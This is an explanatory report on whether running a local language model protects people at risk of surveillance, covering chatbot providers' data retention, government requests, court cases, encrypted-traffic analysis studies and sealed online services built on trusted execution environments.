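# Local language models as protection for people at risk of surveillance

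## How a chatbot runs on a company's server and on a person's own device

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions in ordinary language. Its answers come from a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and computes which piece of text probably comes next. Most people use a language model through ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude. The model then runs on a company's servers, and the user's phone or laptop does little more than send the question and display the reply. A chatbot that works this way is an online chatbot, and the company or body that operates it is the provider. A smaller model, called a local model, can run entirely on the user's own phone or computer, without a server.

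Most people choose between a chatbot on a company's server and one on their own device based on cost, convenience and the quality of the answers. For some, the choice also affects who can obtain the questions they asked.

### People with something to fear from a conversation

In *SoK*, a review of 85 papers, Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021) use "at-risk users" to mean people whose work, identity, location or relationships make digital attacks on them more likely or more harmful than usual. This report uses the term more narrowly, for people who could face arrest, violence, blackmail or the loss of their home or work if a conversation were exposed. The danger often comes from a hostile state, meaning one that punishes people for who they are, what they believe or lawful human rights work. It can also come from a relative, such as a husband or brother.

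Sixty countries criminalise same-sex relationships, according to *AI Is Failing LGBTQ+ People by Recommending Conversion Therapy*, a GO Magazine article on a report by the American advocacy group GLAAD. A gay man in one of these countries may want to know how to answer parents who have found him a wife, or where he can take an HIV test without giving his name. There may be nobody he can safely ask. One interviewee in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (2024) avoided discussing sexuality with people because they might gossip, and found a chatbot safer. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant still in the closet who felt the same way, but also a man who feared that the government might use chatbots to track transgender people and said, "i try not to leave a record".

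In Sudan, volunteers of the Emergency Response Rooms bring food and medical help to civilians in the war. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed 89 of these volunteers, 49 of whom used generative AI in this work. One, who runs programmes for women, said she would never give a chatbot a handwritten list of beneficiaries to turn into a document. Another asks for the general text of a project report and adds names and budgets by hand later. Three more volunteers described similar limits but also described workflows that seemed to include uploading names, numbers or original records.

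The third case is a woman in Indiana, a US state that bans abortion, who asked Microsoft's Copilot about access to abortion clinics. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed her and 17 other chatbot users for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Nine of the 18 were in states with a ban. Most of the 18 readily shared details of their sexual and reproductive health with chatbots. The main exception was abortion, and fear of prosecution was more common in states that ban it.

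So at-risk users do ask chatbots such questions, but there is little evidence of how many do so in hostile states. The Sudanese volunteers came to the survey through personal contacts. Of the 73 people in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, 56 live in the United States, South Africa, the United Kingdom, Brazil or Portugal. Kaleva and colleagues recruited only people who already used chatbots.

### What the computer does with a question

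The program cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model combines these numbers with its parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

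To answer a follow-up question, the model has to work from the whole conversation so far, so something must hold that conversation in readable form at least while it lasts. The model's parameters do not change during a chat, so a downloaded model is the same file after a year of private conversations as it was on the first day. What the user wrote is in the memory and files of the program that runs the model.

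Some developers keep their models' parameters (or weights) private, but others, including Meta and Google, publish them for some models. Anyone may download and run these open-weight models. To fit one on a phone, developers usually quantise it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. This saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Engadget's *How to run a local AI chatbot on your iPhone* lists a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters at 1.81 GB. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up about 6 GB.

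Besides the model file, the user needs a runner, a program that loads the model and provides the chat window. Privacy Guides' *AI Chat*, a page of privacy advice, calls this program a client. Ollama and LM Studio are runners for computers, and PocketPal is one for phones.

### A question sent to an online chatbot

For example, a man whose parents have found him a wife might open ChatGPT on his phone. He types that his family wants him to marry and that he thinks he is gay, and asks what he can tell them. The first copy of his message is in the phone's keyboard and the app before he presses send.

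The ChatGPT app encrypts messages in transit, so whoever runs the Wi-Fi or mobile network can see that the phone is in contact with ChatGPT but cannot read the question. The server then decrypts the message because the model needs the text. Olejnik's *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* describes prompts as "sent in plain text", which is imprecise about transit but correct that the provider receives readable text. An encrypted messenger such as Signal lets only the recipient read a message, and with a chatbot the recipient is the provider. Olejnik adds that some smaller platforms pass prompts through several services, and a copy can remain at each one.

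The question then becomes part of the man's stored chat history. OpenAI states on its help page about consumer data that it stores this content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. A saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT can also save details from a conversation as "memories" and reuse them in later ones. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists device identifiers and the user's general area among the data that Google collects alongside chats in Gemini.

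When a chatbot runs on a company's server, people may read the user's chats. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors access to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out. At Google, human reviewers look at a subset of chats, and the company disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside contractor. This protects the user less if the chat includes their name and town.

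Providers can also train models on the conversation. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of six large American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Training does not normally show the man's question to other users, but deleting the chat afterwards does not remove his words from a model already trained on them.

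When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from the screen at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless the company has already separated it from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. A court order in OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times, for example, made the company keep chats that users had deleted. Files that a user uploaded and saved to the ChatGPT library also remain until the user deletes them there. Google erases Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but it keeps any chat that a reviewer has looked at for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

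Companies still keep a copy of temporary chats, but for less time. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and Google keeps it for 72 hours. Even if a Gemini user has switched off "Keep activity", sending feedback on an answer also sends Google up to 24 hours of chats, which it may keep for three years.

Few users are likely to work this out. Some of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed believed they could delete their data by closing the browser or asking the chatbot to delete it.

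### The same question put to a local model

This time the man has already installed a runner and downloaded a model. Engadget recommends two iPhone apps for this, Locally AI and Private LLM. Both work offline and require no login. Their developers say they collect no usage data, though a user would still want to check that claim.

When he types the same words on his phone, the runner loads the parameters from storage into working memory, turns his question into tokens and computes the answer on the phone's chip. The phone does not send his question to a server, so no company employee can read it, no reviewer can keep it for three years and no developer can train on it. This is true only if the runner does not send data automatically and he has not added a web search tool, which would pass search terms to an outside service.

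A model on a person's own device gives weaker answers because it is far smaller than those in a data centre. It also knows nothing after its training data ends, which for Llama 3.2 is December 2023, according to Engadget. It may be good enough for a question about how to talk to one's parents, but it is no use for a question about a change in the law last month.

The conversation is still on the phone. Runners commonly save a history of it, just as providers do. The phone may also hold other traces, meaning any data that shows that someone used a model or what they wrote to it.

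| Where a copy can exist | Online chatbot | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, screen and working memory of the phone | Readable to anyone who watches or controls the phone | The same |
| Network | Encrypted; the network operator sees contact with the provider | No copy during the chat |
| Computation | Readable on the provider's server | Readable in the phone's memory |
| Stored history | On the provider's systems; its authorised staff can reach it, and so can anyone who can open the account | On the phone; anyone who can unlock it or extract its files can reach it |
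| Further copies | Review files, training data, the provider's contractors | Backups of the phone, if they include the runner's files |

Running a chatbot locally protects a person only by keeping a copy of the conversation from the provider, and a copy still remains on the device. Popular advice tends to promise more. Privacy Guides tells readers that with a local model they can share sensitive information "without worry", and Olejnik writes that no third party can access the data. These claims are right about companies, but a police officer who has the phone could still access the conversation on it.

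The Sudanese interviews contain an example of each danger. The volunteer with the handwritten list cannot trust a service to keep the names secure. A local model could type up the list without sending it anywhere, although she stores such lists in "Drive", and if that is an online drive, the names are already on a company's servers. A medical volunteer who worked near the front line hid his phone or left it at the hospital, because armed men there searched phones and could treat messages or search histories as evidence of support for the other side. He told Ali and colleagues that having a phone "was itself a crime". A local model would not have helped him, and its stored history would have given the armed men more to find.

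An online chatbot can also expose a user's history on the device, because anyone who opens the app while it is signed in can read past conversations. If the user signs out and removes the app, the provider still has a copy, but the history is no longer in plain view on the phone. A local model's history is stored only on the device.

### Three meanings of "on-device AI"

Phone makers and app developers use this phrase for arrangements that differ in exactly the respect that matters here.

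In the first, the model is part of the operating system. Apple developed a family of five models with Google. Two of them run on the device, including AFM 3 Core, which has 3 billion parameters. Google's counterpart for Android phones is Gemini Nano. It is easy to confuse with the Gemini app on the same phone, which is an online chatbot and falls under the retention rules above. A built-in model has a modest advantage for an at-risk user because it comes with the phone, so no one can infer anything about the owner from its presence. But the user has little control over which model it is or what the system does with the text.

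The second is the open-weight model that a user downloads and opens in a runner, as the man did. The user chooses both the model and the runner, and can replace either. However, the app and the model file on the phone are evidence that the user chose to download them.

The third arrangement is a mixed system, which answers easy requests on the device and sends hard ones to a server. Apple Intelligence, the collection of AI features in Apple's products, works this way. In January 2026, Google and Apple said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that these features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. According to WinBuzzer's *How Apple Uses Google Gemini Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute* (2026), the harder requests go to Private Cloud Compute, which includes machines in Google's cloud. Apple presents Private Cloud Compute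 as a sealed online service, meaning that the operator cannot read the messages and users can check this technically. If that is true, it is much better than an ordinary server, but questions sent to it still leave the phone.

A user can check whether a chatbot runs on their phone or on a server by disconnecting the phone from the internet before asking a question. The chatbot will answer only if its model has been downloaded. This is a rough test, because it does not show what the app sends once the phone is back online.

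## Establishing whether the provider's server is the danger

With a local model, the provider has no copy of the conversation. How much that helps depends on whom the user needs to hide from. Brothers who read a man's phone don't need OpenAI's servers and can't get into them, but for a prosecutor who can serve a warrant on the company, the server may be the easiest place to look.

### How advisers assess risk

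Digital-security advisers try to identify the threat to a client before they recommend any tool. Guo, Yang and colleagues interviewed 18 people who give individual advice to activists, journalists, targets of abusive partners and others at risk for *How Experts Personalize Privacy & Security Advice for At-Risk Users*. The advisers ask who might target the client, why, and what that person or government can do. They also ask about the client's devices and accounts, home and family, and the country they live in.

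One adviser admitted recommending a way to protect a client's web browsing without finding out whom the client was hiding from. The method did not conceal his internet address from the right party. Other advisers said that some precautions attract attention. In some regions a second phone looks suspicious, and so does a VPN, a service that carries a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, if few people nearby use one. A local model could also look suspicious if someone searches the user's phone.

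The advisers have little data to work with. One said the task was to "identify scenarios of surveillance and try to estimate how likely they are", but that there were no clear numbers. Clients both overestimate and underestimate the danger. Someone who has lived with an abusive partner may believe him capable of anything, while a woman harassed by strangers every week may have stopped noticing the risk.

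When one adviser does not know a region, they ask the client for the best and worst things that have happened there to people like them. Someone considering a local model could also ask how the police or the family found out. If it was usually through a phone search or an informer, the provider's server is probably not the main danger.

The harm exposure would cause matters as much as how likely exposure is. Most people can accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that an employer sees a chat, but perhaps not the same chance of a prison sentence.

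Guo and colleagues studied how advisers work but did not measure whether their clients ended up safer. Still, the advisers' questions are the right ones to ask about each way a provider's copy can get out.

### What police and courts have obtained

OpenAI sorts government demands into two main kinds: content requests, for what the user typed and what the chatbot replied, and non-content requests, for details such as the user's name, email address and payments. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 13 content requests for the second half of 2024. Its report for the second half of 2025 lists 75, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Non-content requests rose from 57 to 224 and then to 620 over the same periods.

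In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million of ChatGPT's approximately 800 million weekly users. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, received only two content requests in the same six months, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. These figures leave out American national security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to publish only as a range (0 to 249 for this period). They are also a poor guide to the risk for someone the police already suspect.

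The first known US federal search warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025, and Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* describes its origin. The administrator of several websites for child sexual abuse material told an undercover agent about prompts he had typed into ChatGPT and the replies he got. The investigators did not know who he was, so they asked OpenAI for the account behind those prompts. OpenAI apparently complied and sent a spreadsheet.

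Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was narrow enough, because it specified two prompts and their long replies, which were unlikely to match anyone else. She worries that police might later use a warrant to identify everyone who asked ChatGPT a certain question. American police have already served such demands on Google for search terms. She asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant about protest, abortion or gender-affirming care in court, but does not report any attempt to serve one.

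Waldvogel and De Vynck counted 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs (*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, The Washington Post, 2026). The true number is probably higher, because neither police nor parties to a lawsuit have to present everything they collect. The table lists the 2025 warrant and six cases from their article. A local model could have made a difference only where the record came from the provider.

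| Case | Where the record came from | Would a local model have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of child abuse websites, US | OpenAI, under a warrant | Yes, but he had already told an agent some of his prompts |
| Man who threatened his ex-girlfriend, Florida | OpenAI, which alerted the FBI | Yes, but police also had his texts to her |
| Man who wanted to hire a killer, Brazil | OpenAI, which alerted the FBI | Yes |
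| Student who damaged 17 cars, Missouri | His phone, which he let police search | No |
| Executive charged with fraud, New York | Material that the FBI seized at his home | No |
| Tyre salesman in a dispute with his former employer, Michigan | His devices, which his lawyer offered for a search | No |
| Teenager who sued social media companies, US | Not stated | Unclear |

Seven cases are too few to give a reliable proportion. But Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that chats often reach criminal cases because people let officers look through their phones. "The short answer is that most people consent," he said. If the student in Missouri had asked a local model whether the police could know it was him, his question would still have been saved in the runner's history.

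The New York case has drawn attention because the executive, Bradley Heppner, claimed that his chats were confidential. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to work out a defence. The FBI searched his home in November 2025 and took about 31 documents recording these chats. In *United States v. Heppner*, the judge rejected the claim that they were protected like conversations with a lawyer (Rakoff, 2026).

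One of Rakoff's reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company collect chats and pass them to authorities, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. A local model would weaken that reason, because no company would receive the chats. But Rakoff also held that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim, and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use it. Both of these reasons would also apply to a model on his own laptop. Other courts need not follow this ruling, but a person facing charges cannot count on a local model for legal protection.

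Private opponents can also try to obtain chats. OpenAI (2026) has published a procedure for requesting a user's data for a civil case. A husband could try this in a divorce, for example, although OpenAI releases only what the law permits and says it warns the user first when it can.

None of the cases in the table is a prosecution for sexuality, belief or dissent, and neither Pfefferkorn nor Waldvogel and De Vynck report such a prosecution based on a chatbot provider's logs. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the Post worked from public records and local news stories, and nearly all the cases it describes are American. Such a search would probably miss a closed trial in a country that jails gay men. Police can obtain chats from a provider and use them in court, but these sources document no such use against someone for being gay or a dissident, so that remains a fear rather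 than an established practice.

### What a provider reports on its own initiative

OpenAI acted without being asked in the Florida and Brazil cases. The company uses software to scan conversations for signs of dangerous behaviour and passes some to human reviewers. If a reviewer sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI reports the user to the police. The man in Florida had written for months about raping and killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation.

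OpenAI would not tell the Post how often it makes such reports, but it does publish how many it makes about child exploitation. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 of these to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them.

A man who asks how to tell his parents that he is gay falls well outside both rules. The risk is more plausible for someone whose lawful work deals with violence, such as a journalist who pastes in threats from an armed group. Software might flag the text, and an employee would then read it and have to work out who was threatening whom. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe no mistake of this kind.

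The threshold for reporting conversations to the authorities may also fall. OpenAI had banned the account of the alleged gunman in the February 2026 mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not told the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. After these and other deaths, the company said it would be more proactive in telling the authorities about worrying conversations.

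In the Brazilian case, OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, who arrested the user. So a user's words can reach the police in his own country even if the police never asked for them. But this case involved a plan to murder a child, and a hostile state would need the FBI's cooperation to get information this way.

Nobody scans a conversation with a local model, which protects the journalist but also means nobody learns of a real plan to kill someone.

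### Deleted chats and leaks

Deleting a chat helps only if the provider is free to erase it. Under US law, the authorities can ask a company to preserve data while they prepare a formal demand. OpenAI then keeps the data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if asked again, according to its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025). It may tell the user but does not promise to. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven such requests covering 29 accounts, while requests for content covered eight.

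A request of this kind concerns particular accounts, but the order in OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times covered the deleted chats of ordinary users not suspected of anything. In January 2026, a court in copyright litigation against OpenAI said that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily gave the company and that it keeps in the normal course of business. Rakoff quoted this with approval a month later. These two rulings therefore give little support to users who object to such orders.

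A stored conversation can also leak through a security breach at the company or a fault that makes private chats public. The usual legal safeguards then offer no protection, and a relative who could never have obtained a court order can read whatever appears online. Most users cannot judge how likely a leak is at a given provider, and they can limit the damage only by storing less there.

Moving to a local model does not delete the chats already on a provider's server. Someone who switches for safety should also delete those chats early, because it may be too late once the authorities have asked the company to keep them.

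### Requests from a hostile state to a foreign provider

OpenAI serves most of its users through an American company and those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish one. A police force outside the United States can send the American company an order under its own country's law. OpenAI says it may comply if the order would bind a company in that country and disclosure fits US law, international human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. Otherwise the police have to go through government channels, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's.

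On paper, this should protect a gay man whose government wants his chats to jail him for being gay. The protection is less certain in practice, because OpenAI decides for itself what human rights norms require, and police can describe a dissident as a suspect in a fraud or terrorism case. OpenAI doesn't break down requests by country, so nobody outside the company can tell from its reports how often hostile states ask for data or how often it refuses them.

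The reports contain limited evidence about emergency requests, which let police skip the usual legal process if someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A dishonest police force might misuse them. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026 but has not reported their outcomes.

The location of the provider's staff and property also matters. One adviser whom Guo and colleagues interviewed goes through phone settings with clients to make sure their data is not stored in the country whose government threatens them. The same precaution makes sense with chatbots. A government can threaten employees who live under its laws or shut the company out of its market, and a company with nothing in the country is harder to pressure. Because OpenAI stores data around the world, a user cannot easily find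 out which governments can pressure the company.

An American provider's server is therefore a possible but slow and uncertain source of evidence against a man in a country that criminalises him. Police who already have him in custody can get much the same conversation from his phone.

If the woman in Indiana who asked Copilot about abortion clinics had asked ChatGPT instead, her state's prosecutors could seek her chats without a treaty, because OpenAI hands over content on a valid warrant under federal or local US law. OpenAI applies its human rights wording to all government requests, but it would have to defend in court any refusal of a valid US warrant. Pfefferkorn asked whether it would do so for abortion but could not answer. The provider's server may therefore be more dangerous to a woman in Indiana than to a gay man abroad, even though he faces the harsher law.

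OpenAI normally notifies users before it discloses their data to a government. If the law forbids this, for instance through a court's secrecy order, OpenAI notifies them afterwards.

### What the network reveals

A government that controls the country's internet providers can also study the traffic itself, without obtaining anything from OpenAI. Encryption hides the words but not the amount of data or its timing. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces tokens. Each encrypted piece is as long as the text inside it plus a fixed number of bytes, so a long word makes a bigger packet than a short one.

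*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a question. The two Microsoft researchers prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on wordings left out of the training data.

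Each program's score combines precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of target conversations that it catches. A perfect program would score 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 97%. The best scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84%, and for Amazon's models, at 71 to 78%.

A real eavesdropper, such as the police, would have to find a few such conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a mix of one target conversation per 10,000 others. They estimated that, for 17 models, a program could catch at least 5%, and usually 20%, of the target conversations without any false alarms.

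That estimate is fragile. The published numbers are consistent with a test on only about 2,300 ordinary conversations, which is too few to establish how many false alarms there would be among 10,000, even if the test produced none. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the projected precision is 100% when the program is set to catch a fifth of the target conversations and 10.5% when it is set to catch half. A single false alarm in the test would be enough to account for the drop. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

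The researchers also tested only one narrow topic. To find gay men, the police would have to train a program for each chatbot on questions about homosexuality in the languages people use. More data and longer conversations would probably help the police, but the noise of a real network would make detection harder.

Several providers have since changed their services: OpenAI and xAI in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a reply to disguise the length of the words. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the research, calls the remaining risk on its Azure cloud service no longer practical, but Microsoft is judging its own product, and the score is still high. Other providers declined to make changes, and several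 never answered the researchers.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, studied medical and legal applications built on models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. They recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation from encrypted traffic, despite the defences in use. If this holds for ordinary chatbots, an eavesdropper could learn far more than a conversation's topic.

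In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used a program to sort traffic into six kinds of request, such as summarising a text or writing code. It was right 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. But the six kinds produce replies of very different lengths, and the program only had to choose among them, because every conversation belonged to one of the six. The researchers also ran the models themselves, so they did not test the defences of any commercial chatbot. Accurately recognising requests for code does not mean that the program could detect a question about HIV.

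When Microsoft disclosed the problem in November 2025, iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported that there was no indication anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Researchers have demonstrated traffic analysis in experiments, but its use by a hostile state is still only a fear. Microsoft suggests that worried users avoid sensitive topics on networks they do not trust, or use a VPN. Where the state controls the whole network, the first suggestion means never discussing sensitive topics with the chatbot. The advisers' warning about places where VPNs are rare applies to the second. A local model sends no reply over the network, so there is no traffic pattern to analyse.

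### Chatbots hosted inside a hostile state

A foreign government that wants data from OpenAI faces obstacles: distance, American law and the company's willingness to refuse. These don't protect users if the provider is in the hostile state itself, as with the Iranian chatbots available during the 2026 internet shutdown. The state can order the company to hand over its records and arrest the staff if they refuse. It can also require the company to watch for certain topics. The user may never hear about it, and a privacy policy protects the user only to the extent that the company is free to follow it.

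It is often impossible to find out whether a particular domestic chatbot passes conversations to the police. Advisers face the same problem with other software. One told Guo and colleagues that little was known about how Chinese messaging apps monitor their users. As a precaution, this adviser recommends iPhones to clients at higher risk, even when those clients would prefer something else.

The same caution is reasonable with a chatbot that a hostile state can control. The state's power over the provider is reason enough, even without a known prosecution. A local model helps most in this situation because it keeps the conversation away from a company that cannot safely refuse the state's demands. Until users have one, they should type into a domestic chatbot only what they would be willing to let the police read.

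## Comparing a local model with online services that limit what the operator can read

A user who worries about the provider's server has options besides a local model. Some online services keep conversations for less time or don't learn who is asking. A few run on servers designed to prevent even the operator from reading conversations. These services can offer larger models than a phone can run, so an at-risk user should consider them before accepting a local model's weaker answers.

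### Temporary chats and privacy settings

The easiest precaution is to open a temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat stays out of the user's history and OpenAI does not train on it. But OpenAI still keeps the text in readable form for up to 30 days, and Google keeps the text of its temporary chats in readable form for 72 hours. Authorities who act within that time can ask Google to preserve the chat, so Gadget Review's *Google Gemini Gets Smarter (And More Private) With New Chat Features* overstates the protection when it calls Google's version "genuine privacy protection".

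Short retention helps most when an investigation starts late. If police arrest a man in June, OpenAI should no longer have his temporary chat from March. A brother who opens the app will not find the chat in the list either. But OpenAI says that if the user chooses to personalise a temporary chat, ChatGPT may draw on memories from older conversations. A reply could bring up something he would rather not have on the screen. A temporary chat also becomes an ordinary one if he saves it.

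Other settings do less than their names suggest. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" stops OpenAI from training on new chats but does not delete or hide saved ones, according to OpenAI's *Data controls FAQ*. Some ChatGPT users can also lock chats, which keeps them out of the sidebar, search and notifications. This may hide them from a curious relative, but OpenAI still has them. With Gemini's "Keep Activity" off, Google still uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers (Google, 2026).

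### Hiding who is asking

Some chatbots work without an account, so the provider has no name or email address to attach to a question, but it may still keep the question. Google, for example, can hold a signed-out Gemini conversation for up to 72 hours, according to ConductAtlas' *72-Hour Retention for Signed-Out Users*. The provider's server also receives the user's IP address, which the user's internet service provider can usually match to a subscriber.

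A relay, such as a VPN, forwards the user's traffic so that the chatbot provider sees the relay's address instead of the user's. The provider can still read the question, but the VPN company, which knows the user's address, cannot, because the question is encrypted. A service that offers other companies' chatbots through its own website also hides the user's address from those companies, but the service itself handles the text and could read it.

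Neither method helps if the question itself identifies the user. A man who names his village and the cousin his parents want him to marry has told the provider who he is. Signing in to his usual account would also undo the benefit of the relay.

### Services that encrypt the saved history

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in July 2025. As Proton described it then, Lumo encrypts saved conversations with a key that only the user can unlock. Proton therefore cannot read them or give the police readable copies.

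Lumo's model needs the text to answer, so Proton's servers process each new message in readable form. Proton promises not to keep logs of these messages, and users have to trust that it doesn't. A court that wanted a user's old chats would get nothing useful from Proton, but an order to record new messages, or an intruder on the server, could expose what the user writes from then on.

Root.cz's *Autor Signalu přišel se šifrovaným AI Confer* mentions Lumo as another chatbot that aims at privacy. But Confer is also meant to stop its operator from reading messages while the model answers them.

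### How a sealed online service works

In principle, a server could use fully homomorphic encryption to compute an answer without ever decrypting the question. This technique lets a computer add two encrypted numbers, for example, and produce an encrypted sum. *AI Assistants* (nyudetail) describes it as still far too slow for AI models. Sealed online services therefore decrypt the question, but only inside a protected part of the server's hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

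Suppose the man with the arranged marriage uses such a service. His question goes through these steps:

1. The server's processor reserves an area of memory for the chatbot program. It encrypts this memory and blocks other software from reading it, including the tools that the operator's administrators use.
2. The processor takes a measurement of the program. This is a checksum, a short value calculated from the code, and it changes if anyone alters the code.
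3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key that ultimately depends on the chip maker. This signed statement is a remote attestation. The app on the man's phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of the published versions. If they don't match, the app sends nothing.
4. The phone and the protected program agree on a temporary encryption key that the operator does not learn. The app encrypts the question with it, and only that program can decrypt it.
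5. The program computes the answer, encrypts it for the phone and discards the text. If the code is public, outside researchers can check that it contains no instruction to keep a copy.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system of this kind built on Nvidia's H100 chip and reports that the protection added only a small delay with large models. A sealed service can therefore use a large model.

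The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, lists three guarantees that a service of this kind must provide: nobody can copy the data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user's device gets proof of this. The service needs all three because encrypted memory doesn't protect users if the program running in it sends every message to the police.

### The sealed services now available

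Private Cloud Compute, the server side of Apple Intelligence, belongs in this category. Apple uses a public log to publish every version of the server software it deploys (Unmitigated Risk, 2026), so researchers can inspect what the servers run. The check in step 3 happens on the user's device, so Apple cannot simply declare a server safe. According to *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025), the design also requires that a server keep nothing after it has answered and that nobody be able to steer a chosen person's requests to a chosen machine.

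Google announced its counterpart, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, initially for certain features on its Pixel phones. It is also designed as a sealed service, but it may not cover the ordinary Gemini app, which has the retention rules described above.

Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal. It was running in November 2026, when *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reported his claim that only users can read their chats. Confer combines a sealed service with an encrypted history. According to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted, it stores past conversations on its servers, encrypted with a key that stays on the user's devices. Users log in with a passkey, a secret that the device stores in place of a password. Anyone who can unlock the phone and use the passkey could presumably open the history.

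The free version of Confer uses a fairly limited model. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* warns that it may refuse some questions, such as ones that would be censored in China. Such refusals would be a serious drawback for a dissident. The paid version offers other models. When Confer launched, heise online could not establish which model the service used (*Confer*).

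Meta's Incognito Chat may reach far more people because it is part of WhatsApp. Meta launched it in May 2026 and was still extending it to more users in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). It was not available in India at launch (Sachdeva, *WhatsApp Adds Incognito Chat with Meta AI for Private AI Conversations*). It accepts only text and runs on Private Processing, Meta's sealed system for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta says it saves nothing, and the session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone. A local model runner that saves its history would leave more on the phone.

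The risk with WhatsApp is that a user opens the wrong kind of chat. An ordinary conversation with Meta AI lacks the protection of a message to a friend, and Meta may use it to improve its models. Madhyamam's *WhatsApp AI chats are not all end-to-end encrypted*, a Malayalam news report from India, repeats WhatsApp's own advice not to tell Meta AI secrets.

Marlinspike told his interviewer that ChatGPT and Claude "are not operating private services". He runs a competitor, but the retention rules and disclosures to police described earlier support his claim. He also thinks the large companies could build a private service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Trusted VMs* describes a system that would keep data encrypted except while a model processes it. This research does not mean that the ordinary Claude app works this way.

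### Mistakes that the user's phone cannot detect

The security firm Trail of Bits examined Private Processing before Meta launched it. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protection.

One flaw was that the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message to another server. The measurement would have stayed the same, so the check on the user's phone would have succeeded.

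Another flaw was that attestations included no proof that they were recent. Someone who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its attestation and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere. WhatsApp would have accepted the old attestation and sent users' messages there. Meta now ties each attestation to a single connection.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low severity or informational. Trail of Bits concluded that sealed services can work but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. It therefore matters whether independent experts have examined a service, because an ordinary user can't tell from a successful check whether the service has this kind of security flaw.

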